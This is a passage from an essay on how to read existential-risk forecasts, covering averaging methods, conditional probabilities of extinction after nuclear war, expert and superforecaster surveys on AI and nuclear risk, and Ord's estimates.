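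Readers objected that a subjective probability has to be the simple mean over the possibilities. Suppose the chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. A bet on the game pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is the simple mean, 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who used that figure would expect to lose $11 on average and would refuse a good bet.

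The essay's own results raise the same problem. In 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35%. If each forecast is an equally likely description of the world, those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6%, even if the risk in every other forecast is zero. The comparison with aliens also fails here, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that the number of alien civilizations was zero, which the average number doesn't give. For AI, the quantity is already a probability, and averaging it over the possibilities gives the overall probability.

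*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects more generally that averaging odds can produce probabilities that do not sum to 100%. In one example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while averaging the probabilities directly gives each event one third. The post argues that averaging probabilities is right when one expert is reliable and nobody knows which.

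Combining forecasts from different people may call for a method other than a simple mean. Several people replying to *Average probabilities, not log odds* pointed out that medians and averages of odds have done better than simple means on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. In one reply's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. Their simple mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In some other cases, no average works. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, someone who knows all the evidence should be at 10%.

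Bates could use this as a defence by treating the 5,000 results as forecasts to combine rather than as possible worlds. But each result mixes answers from different people, and usually nobody in the survey held that combination of views. It would be better to combine the forecasts of the 42 real respondents, whose geometric mean was 2.3%. Averaging odds has worked on questions that resolve within months or years, but that is only weak evidence about how to combine opinions on an existential catastrophe.

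Bates replied that either mean only summarized the full distribution, so the choice between them was not the point, and that the preference for the geometric mean was weak. But Bates agreed that the choice decided whether the essay should change the Future Fund's number. The fund's prize thresholds for its 15% estimate were 7% and 35%. A result of 1.6% is well below the lower threshold, while 9.65% is between the two.

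The objectors are right about the 1.6%. The essay's own method gives a probability of 9.65%, or about 17% if each person's answers are kept together. Being unsure about the steps does not in itself make a catastrophe less likely. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the winners who shared $225,000 in Open Philanthropy's later contest, but the contest was meant to find new considerations, so the prize is not an endorsement of the figure.

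### What the spread of results tells a reader

Bates defended the distribution with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that one local electrician did terrible work. If that electrician wired the house, the risk is 50% a year, and otherwise it is about 1%. The overall probability still matters for pricing insurance, but the owner now has a good reason to find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and to have a plan for each case.

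However, the survey measured how much people disagree, not how much the risk varies between possible worlds. One respondent might think that something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate. Another might think alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and consider the two equally likely. Both would answer 50%, but only the second expects research to reveal a much higher or lower risk. The survey therefore shows that about half of the random combinations of these people's answers give a risk below 3%, but not that we probably live in a low-risk world.

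The spread of estimates is better evidence of where forecasters disagree. The 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 75.9% on average, against 57% for all 42. Their averages on the other steps were much closer to the whole group's. The superforecasters also differed from Carlsmith mainly over whether people could contain an AI that had started to seek power, so evidence on that question could change many people's overall estimates.

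Survey answers alone don't show how much anyone can do about the risk. Suppose a quarter of experts say that aligning AGI will almost certainly be easy, and the rest say it will almost certainly be too hard. If the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology, extra effort may change little in either case. But the experts may give the same answers because they disagree about whether AGI will be built by a few well-funded companies that can afford careful alignment work or by anyone with a computer. Governments could influence who builds it.

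## How likely is extinction given a nuclear war or another global catastrophe?

People use "nuclear risk" to mean the probability of a nuclear war, the probability that such a war would wipe out humanity, or the product of the two. For the next hundred years, Ord estimates a 5% chance of a nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe, which gives a 0.1% chance of both. His last two figures include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

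Many authors publish only the unconditional probability, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it would cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, lists a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that put extinction from nuclear wars before 2100 at 1%. It also lists a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong that gave 0.005% for an "infinite impact" from nuclear war by 2115, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery. The first figure is 200 times the second, but readers can't tell whether the gap comes from different views of how likely a war is or of how deadly it would be.

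### Which nuclear war?

A conditional estimate also depends on which wars count. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, sets out four scenarios for researchers to model: a single detonation, an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers, and two larger exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads. All four would satisfy the condition "given a nuclear war".

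The probability of extinction given a nuclear war is an average over wars of different sizes, weighted by how likely each size is. In a hypothetical example, two forecasters agree about how dangerous each size of war would be and disagree only about how likely each size is.

| If there is a nuclear war, it involves | Chance of extinction | Forecaster A's weights | Forecaster B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
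| A few detonations | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| A few hundred | 0.1% | 20% | 30% |
| Thousands | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Extinction given any nuclear war | | 0.52% | 2.03% |

B's estimate is four times A's, but both would answer 5% if someone asked about a war with thousands of detonations.

A broader definition of nuclear war makes such a war more likely but makes extinction less likely if one occurs. The product of the two probabilities stays the same as long as both refer to the same wars. Suppose there is a 20% chance of some nuclear war this century and a 2% chance of one with thousands of detonations, and that the chance of extinction is 0.52% given any nuclear war and 5% given the larger kind. Multiplying 20% by 0.52% gives about 0.1%, as does multiplying 2% by 5%. But multiplying 20% by 5% gives 1%, which is about ten times too high. Multiplying Ord's 2% estimate, which is conditional on a full-scale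 war, by the probability of any nuclear attack would be the same mistake.

### From war to extinction

Most of the debate about extinction from nuclear war concerns nuclear winter. For nuclear winter to kill everyone, enough weapons must hit places that burn, and the fires must lift enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years. The cold and dark must then ruin harvests and cause a famine, and the survivors must fail to recover.

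Researchers disagree about how many weapons a nuclear war would involve. The National Academies found that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles contain. Some also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, though about half is more likely.

The effect on the climate depends heavily on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere it can last for years. How much soot reaches the stratosphere depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city, how rubble burns, and how much soot the rain removes on the way up. Researchers don't understand any of these well. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But that smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the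 worst case that climate modellers usually consider is 150 million tonnes, at least 7,500 times as much. The fires are better evidence that soot can rise and spread this way than that a war would produce so much of it.

Simulations published in *Nature Food* in 2022 estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect crops, fish and food supplies. Crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war simulated, and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest.

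| War | Weapons | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The largest war in the table involves more than twice as many weapons as the National Academies' largest scenario, though the Academies' committee noted that the number used in a real war could be well above or below the number in its scenario.

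Even in the worst case, about a billion people would survive the war and the famine, out of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion used in the simulations. Australia would do much better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing.

The National Academies' study can't settle how far to trust these numbers, because its committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes. The committee did conclude that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next, and judged it to be greatest for fires and emissions and for the effects that depend on human behaviour. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided, and the XPT's forecasters were too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a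 catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the survivors of a collapse of civilisation would die out within about a generation. In one case, which resembles the worst famine but is more severe, a catastrophe kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes something like a nuclear winter, leaving 800 million survivors. She thought extinction was very unlikely in that case, and still fairly unlikely with 99.99% dead and 800,000 survivors. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

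Rodriguez's main reason was that survivors would be scattered in many groups, and all of them would have to die out. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, that chance rises to 45%, but she thought 99% was far too pessimistic for groups of that size.

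The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a cold period that outlasts everyone's food, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlated fates would make her estimate too low, but argued that conditions would vary too much between regions for the correlation to be strong.

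If Rodriguez is right, the dispute over soot matters a great deal for the number of deaths but much less for the probability of extinction. Someone could accept the worst famine estimate as certain, given a full-scale war, and still think extinction unlikely because the survivors would probably not die out. But she did not consider the possibility that survivors live on for thousands of years without ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Ord's 2% has to include that outcome, so there is good reason for it to be higher than an estimate of extinction alone.

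### Two forecasts from October 2022

The estimates above all assume a nuclear war. In October 2022, with Russia losing ground in Ukraine and making nuclear threats, several people tried to estimate the probabilities of the steps that might lead to such a war. In *Why I think there’s a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war* (2022), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, multiplied three probabilities to get his estimate. Samotsvety, the group behind the 38% estimate for AI, multiplied three of its own to estimate the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London.

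| Step | Tegmark | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine: 30% | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine: 16% |
| Escalation | NATO attacks Russia with conventional weapons: 80% | Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine: 9.6% |
| Result | All-out nuclear war: 70% | A nuclear weapon hits London: 23% |
| Escalation and result combined | 56% | 2.2% |
| All three steps | 17% | 0.36% |

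Tegmark's total is about 46 times Samotsvety's. Their probabilities of Russia using a nuclear weapon differ by a factor of less than two, and their probabilities for what happens afterwards differ by a factor of 25. The end points are different, since a nuclear war might not include a strike on London. But an all-out war between the United States and Russia would certainly spread beyond Ukraine, so Samotsvety's probability of such a war following Russian use can be at most 9.6%, its probability of any spread beyond Ukraine. Tegmark's 56% is nearly six times that limit. The time periods also differ, since Samotsvety allowed up to a year for each step and Tegmark set no deadline.

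Tegmark expected NATO to strike Russia because NATO leaders had said they would respond forcefully, and he thought Russia would regard an attack such as the sinking of its Black Sea fleet as a declaration of war. The history of nuclear near misses had convinced him that both sides were much better at escalating than at de-escalating. Samotsvety's forecasters mostly thought that nobody would want the war to spread, and that a first Russian strike would probably be small, to avoid nuclear retaliation. But their estimates of the chance that it would spread within a year ranged from 0.001% to 40%, and one forecaster worried about the whole method because breaking the nuclear taboo would create a situation without precedent.

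Readers of Tegmark's post mainly disputed his first step, that Putin would almost certainly lose power, and perhaps his life, if he accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. They pointed out that Saddam Hussein had stayed in power after a stalemate with Iran and a defeat in Kuwait. Tegmark replied that Argentina's military rulers fell after losing the Falklands War, but said he would consider lowering the 30%. Lowering it would not have made much difference to the disagreement, since Tegmark's chain still gives 9% with Samotsvety's 16% in place of his 30%.

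Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine over the following year. Samotsvety had given that outcome an 84% chance, and Tegmark's estimate implies 70% if it covers a year, so the outcome only slightly favours Samotsvety's estimate. The estimates for the later steps remain untested because they were conditional on Russia using a nuclear weapon.

Neither chain ends in extinction. Tegmark put the chance of all-out war at one in six. If that war had the 2% chance of ending humanity's potential that Ord gives a full-scale war, the risk of existential catastrophe from the crisis would have been about 0.3%.

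Samotsvety also asked its forecasters directly for the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October. Their combined estimate was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.02% from a version of the chain that allowed a month for each step. The chain's estimate was lower even though it covered a longer period, possibly because it left out wars that did not begin with a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One forecaster thought most of the risk came from false alarms.

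### What a nuclear expert objected to

In an earlier forecast, made in March 2022 for people deciding whether to leave London, Samotsvety put the chance of being killed there by a nuclear weapon in the next month at 24 in a million (0.0024%). That number combined eight forecasts, after dropping the highest and lowest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the individual answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of about four million.

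Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, went through the forecast step by step later that month.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear weapons within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| An alert resident has not managed to leave | 25% | 70% |
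| Someone in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Product | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's total is about fifteen times higher, and the largest difference is again over escalation. He objected that 18% implies people can probably keep a nuclear war limited, which strategists have disputed since the start of the Cold War. London has the kind of political and military leadership that Russian doctrine targets. He also quoted the general in charge of American nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that a yearly exercise always ended badly, "meaning it ends with global nuclear war". Scoblic stressed that his own numbers were very uncertain. He cited James Acton, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and felt unable to estimate the probability of nuclear use even to within a factor of ten.

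Samotsvety's forecasters accepted that the expert's pessimism was a reason to raise their estimate a little, but denied that ignorance about escalation implied 50%. If the war could go four ways, such as an isolated accident or a conflict contained within Europe, they argued, complete ignorance would give each 25%. Scoblic replied that the answer then depends on how many outcomes one lists. Psychologists find this effect, called partition dependence, in experiments, and neither side had a neutral way to divide up the possibilities.

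He also wanted the chain to begin with a conventional war, because forecasters can learn from NATO and Russia's long history of avoiding one. He gave a 5% chance of such a war within a year and a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, which multiply to 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. Samotsvety's October summary of his forecast gave the 5% as his probability of a nuclear exchange within a month. Multiplying that by 65% produced a 3.2% monthly chance of a strike on London. His actual numbers give about 0.07%, nearly fifty times less.

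### Recovering a hidden conditional estimate

Forecasters who never state a conditional estimate sometimes publish enough to work it out. If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then P(extinction and catastrophe) is just P(extinction), and the ratio formula becomes

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe).

XPT participants estimated the probability of both a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median answers for 2100, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, with the conditional estimates they imply.

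| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |

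The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. This is because they seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone (last column). Participants argued that a nuclear war would probably hit the Southern Hemisphere less than the Northern and would miss remote places such as isolated Pacific islands. Some made a similar point about AI, which they thought would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places. But others thought that an AI might use up resources humans need to survive, or make the Earth uninhabitable.

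For both AI and nuclear weapons, the experts' probability of extinction was between seven and eight times the superforecasters'. For AI, most of that gap comes from the probability of a catastrophe, which was 5.6 times as high among the experts, while their implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe was only 1.4 times as high. For nuclear weapons, the experts' probability of a catastrophe was twice as high, and most of the gap comes from their implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe, which was 3.7 times as high. The institute suggested that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

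Pandemics have the lowest ratios, but these are the least reliable numbers in the table. The tournament left out pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the figures come from a single survey afterwards, with no discussion between forecasters. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events would not necessarily have given a better answer. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Each is the probability of a laboratory infection multiplied by the probability of a failure to contain it, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

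The estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on the condition chosen. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then, and a 0.001% chance of extinction. By the same method, the chance of extinction is 0.2% given the catastrophe, but one-eighth of that, 0.025%, given only the deadly attack.

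### How far to trust the ratios

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe may give a conditional estimate that no forecaster holds. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe and extinction probabilities of (1%, 0.5%), (4%, 0.04%) and (10%, 0.1%). The medians are 4% and 0.1%, which imply a conditional estimate of 2.5%, but the forecasters' own conditional estimates are 50%, 1% and 1%. The institute could avoid this by dividing each person's answers before taking the median.

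Extinction also does not always involve a catastrophe as the XPT defines it. If birth rates collapsed and humanity died out over a century, too few people would die in any five-year period for it to count as a catastrophe. The 2100 deadline causes a different error. If a war in 2098 killed half of humanity and the survivors died out in 2110, only the war would count, so the ratio would underestimate the chance that such a war eventually causes extinction.

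Deadlines might partly explain why the ratios rise so steeply over time. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' answers imply ratios of 0.2% for 2030, 0.5% for 2050 and 1.9% for 2100, compared with 1%, 4% and 18% for AI. Forecasters may expect an AI catastrophe to become more likely to cause extinction as AI becomes more capable. It is harder to see why a nuclear catastrophe should become nine times as likely to cause extinction, since the superforecasters expected only slightly more warheads in 2040 than in 2024.

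A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Members of the public who answered the same questions gave a 10% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction, which implies a conditional estimate of 20%, ten times the superforecasters' figure. They gave 1% for extinction by both 2030 and 2050, possibly because they treated 1% as the lowest answer they could give. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". If the superforecasters' true belief about nuclear extinction were 0.01% instead of 0.074%, their implied conditional estimate would fall from 1.9% to 0.25%.

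The 1.9% is close to Ord's 2%, but they are estimates of different things. Ord estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe given a full-scale nuclear war. The XPT's figures are for extinction alone, given that nuclear weapons have killed more than a tenth of humanity, which a full-scale war might not do.

### Forecasts to 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) later used a much lower threshold. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

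Dividing the XPT's answers by these estimates does not show how often a war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million, because the nested method needs both answers to come from the same people at the same time. The two studies surveyed different groups, and the XPT took place in 2022, when the war in Ukraine had just begun. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of the larger disaster by 2050, and dividing that by 1% gives 183%, which is impossible. The XPT's forecasts cover five extra years, but that is too few to explain the excess. The XPT's nuclear experts gave a 3.4% chance, which would imply 68%. That figure looks plausible but is invalid for the same reason.

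Multiplying the 5% by Ord's 2% also would not give the risk of existential catastrophe by 2045. In the *Nature Food* simulations, even the smallest war between India and Pakistan killed 27 million people directly, so it would count as a catastrophe in the 2024 study, but Ord's 2% was not meant for a war that small.

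## What do estimates assume about human responses, other disasters and the argument itself?

An estimate that looks unconditional can still depend on assumptions that readers may not notice. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, for example, allows for people starting to take the risks more seriously. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compared his business-as-usual figure, one in three, to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expected humanity to remove one bullet, and thought it could remove both if it organised itself well enough.

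### Why Ord expects a response

Ord rates unaligned AI and engineered pandemics as the two largest risks, but in 2020 he did not think either could really cause an existential catastrophe within a year. He expected that as the technologies came closer, people would see signs of their power that nobody could ignore, including near misses. He also thought the arguments for taking existential risk seriously could persuade almost anyone. In his view, people worried about the risk had often presented it in a "nerdy" way, multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives, when they could simply have said that it would be terrible to lose everything people value.

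The two figures are not enough to work out how likely Ord thought a response was, because the answer also depends on how much a response would reduce the risk. If it would remove nearly all the risk, a 50% chance of a response lowers the total from one in three to about one in six. If it would only reduce the risk to one in twelve, the chance of a response has to be about 67%, since 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/12 = 1/6. Someone who accepted Ord's one in three but thought a response unlikely would put the total risk well above one in six.

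Ord preferred one in six as his main estimate partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at its present level or that it keeps growing at its present rate. If spending on reducing a risk has been doubling every five years, then over the next twenty years it would stay the same under the first definition and grow sixteenfold under the second. The starting date also matters, because an estimate that assumes 2020 levels of effort would be out of date if governments had become much more active by 2026.

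Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), pointed out that a risk can fall because people act or because they discover that it was always lower than they thought. The risk from climate change had fallen in both ways. Action had kept carbon emissions below business as usual. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming seem less likely.

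The narrower range is a reason to lower both a business-as-usual estimate and an unconditional one. Lower emissions don't change a business-as-usual estimate, which assumes that nobody cut emissions, and they are a reason to lower an unconditional estimate only if the cuts were larger than the estimator had expected.

The evidence is mixed on whether Ord was right to expect a response. COVID-19 was the kind of warning he hoped would prompt people to act, but he found spending on defences against future pandemics disappointingly weak in the UK and even worse in the US. Governments moved faster on AI. In late 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety, and the US and UK each set up a national safety institute. Ord said in 2024 that none of his estimates had changed very much.

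### Two scenarios without weights

Experts don't have to predict how people will respond to a risk if a survey asks about each possible response separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk this way between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said and why. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

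The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The average probability of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities", such as AI systems that can deceive people or develop weapons, was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, the averages were 16.6% and 7%.

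In these estimates, harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A disaster could pass either threshold without threatening humanity's long-term potential, so these are not estimates of existential catastrophe.

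They are not unconditional estimates either, because each one assumes a particular response. The law of total probability would combine them, but it needs the probability of each scenario, which the experts were not asked for. If these were the only two possibilities, the absolute figures would be:

| Chance that business as usual continues | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
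| 100% | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| 75% | 19.1% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| 25% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| 0% | 12% | 7% |

The absolute probability could still be lower than the bottom row if governments ban the most advanced systems, or higher than the top row if developers abandon precautions they already take. The weights also depend on the risks, because a fierce race between developers makes unsafe releases more likely and agreement on new precautions less likely. Someone who is very worried about competition between developers should therefore hesitate to give the scenario with mitigations much weight.

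Even the 12% and 7% estimates average over different conditions. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts' answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another strict laws.

Adding up the different risks would also be a mistake. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and those chances would add up to at least 180%. One disaster could count under several headings, and the survey did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the risks would cause catastrophic harm. If a single person held all of the average estimates, that chance could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest of them, to 100%.

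Researchers can also make estimates for different scenarios of technological progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Here too, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is to calculate the absolute risk.

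### Forecasts that change the response

An estimator who tries to predict how people will respond must also consider that the estimate might affect their response. A forecast is self-defeating if people respond to it in a way that makes it wrong. Wiblin and colleagues record Ord's remark that it is difficult to define an estimate that accounts for whether people will follow the estimator's own advice.

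Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and they will act only if an official forecast puts the risk at 20% or more. No published forecast can be right, because any forecast of 20% or more leads to a risk of 5%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 30%.

A more gradual response removes this difficulty. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of acting if the forecast is zero, and this chance rises by two percentage points for every point added to the forecast. A forecast of 30% then gives a 70% chance of action, and the risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. But publishing 12.5% would reduce the chance of action to 35% and raise the risk to about 21%. Only a forecast of about 18.3% stays correct after governments read it, because it gives a 46.7% chance of action and therefore a risk of 18.3%. Finding this forecast requires knowing how governments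 would react to every possible forecast, and nobody has that knowledge.

The conditional estimates, 30% without action and 5% with it, are correct in both examples whatever governments read, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any overall estimate. Governments can also see from them how much acting would reduce the risk, which they can't see from a forecast of 18.3%.

Most estimates probably have little effect on the risk, since few forecasters have much influence on governments. But Ord wrote *The Precipice* partly to persuade people to respond, so in principle his one in six estimate should include the book's effect. Similarly, an essay in the Future Fund's contest that convinced the fund that the risk given AGI was 35% instead of 15% might have led it to spend more on reducing that risk.

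A low estimate can also defeat itself if it persuades a government to cancel its precautions, because the risk may then end up higher than the estimate. In either case, it is hard to judge the forecaster afterwards. If governments act on a warning of a 30% risk and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have been right, but it will look much like a false alarm.

### Leaving out earlier disasters

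Samotsvety estimates a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". The estimate is conditional on no catastrophe happening before anyone builds APS systems.

To see the effect of removing the clause, suppose there is a 10% chance that a nuclear war or pandemic ends advanced technology before APS systems exist, and that nobody rebuilds it by 2100. The unconditional chance of a takeover is then

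0.90 × 25% + 0.10 × 0% = 22.5%.

If the chance of the earlier catastrophe were 30%, the chance of a takeover would be 17.5%. The zero in the calculation assumes that the catastrophe rules out a takeover this century, but survivors might recover in time to build dangerous AI. If the chance of a takeover after the catastrophe were 5%, the overall chance in the 10% case would be 23%.

Removing the clause lowers the estimated risk from AI because something else might destroy civilisation first, so the lower figure does not mean that existential catastrophe is less likely overall. If the earlier catastrophe in the 10% case is also existential, the chance of one or the other is 10% + 22.5%, or 32.5%. Adding 10% to the published 25% would give 35%, which is too high because it applies the AI risk even to futures in which civilisation has already collapsed.

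Samotsvety did not say how likely its forecasters thought an earlier catastrophe was, but two of its other estimates give some indication. It gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. If transformative AI and AGI were the same thing, and an earlier catastrophe would prevent either, these estimates would imply about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe (1 − 73/81).

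This 10% risk of an earlier catastrophe is probably too high, because the questions defined the two kinds of AI differently. The highest individual answer was 99.5% for transformative AI but 80% for AGI. If the clause explained the whole difference, the forecaster who gave 99.5% must have thought there was at least a 20% chance of an earlier catastrophe. More likely, some forecasters thought the definition of AGI was harder to meet.

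The condition that no other catastrophe comes first matters most when the other risks are large. The interview lists Ord's estimates as 1/10 for unaligned AI, 1/30 for engineered pandemics and roughly 1/30 for a group of other risks, which add up to one in six, or 16.7%. If each estimate instead assumed that no other catastrophe came first, and the risks were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30, or 15.9%, less than a percentage point lower. But for a pessimist who gives 50% to AI and 30% to everything else, the total is 80% by addition and 65% by the second method.

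The date when dangerous AI arrives also matters. If other catastrophes had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of one would be about 5% between 2022 and 2070, but less than 1% between 2022 and 2030. The clause therefore matters little to forecasters who now expect very capable AI within a few years, and more to those who expect it late in the century.

### If the argument is wrong

An estimate can take account of every response and every other disaster and still be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning. Ord and colleagues develop this point in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument for the estimate is sound, the law of total probability gives

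P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X|A). In their example this is one in a billion, while the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are each one in a thousand. The two terms are then:

- Catastrophe with a sound argument: 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion.
- Catastrophe with a flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

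The total is just over one in a million, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.1%. Having someone check the argument would reduce the total by nearly half if it halved the chance of a mistake.

Scientific mistakes are common enough to matter for these estimates. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but they have also made them when the stakes were high. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had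 left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main examples are particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying anything.

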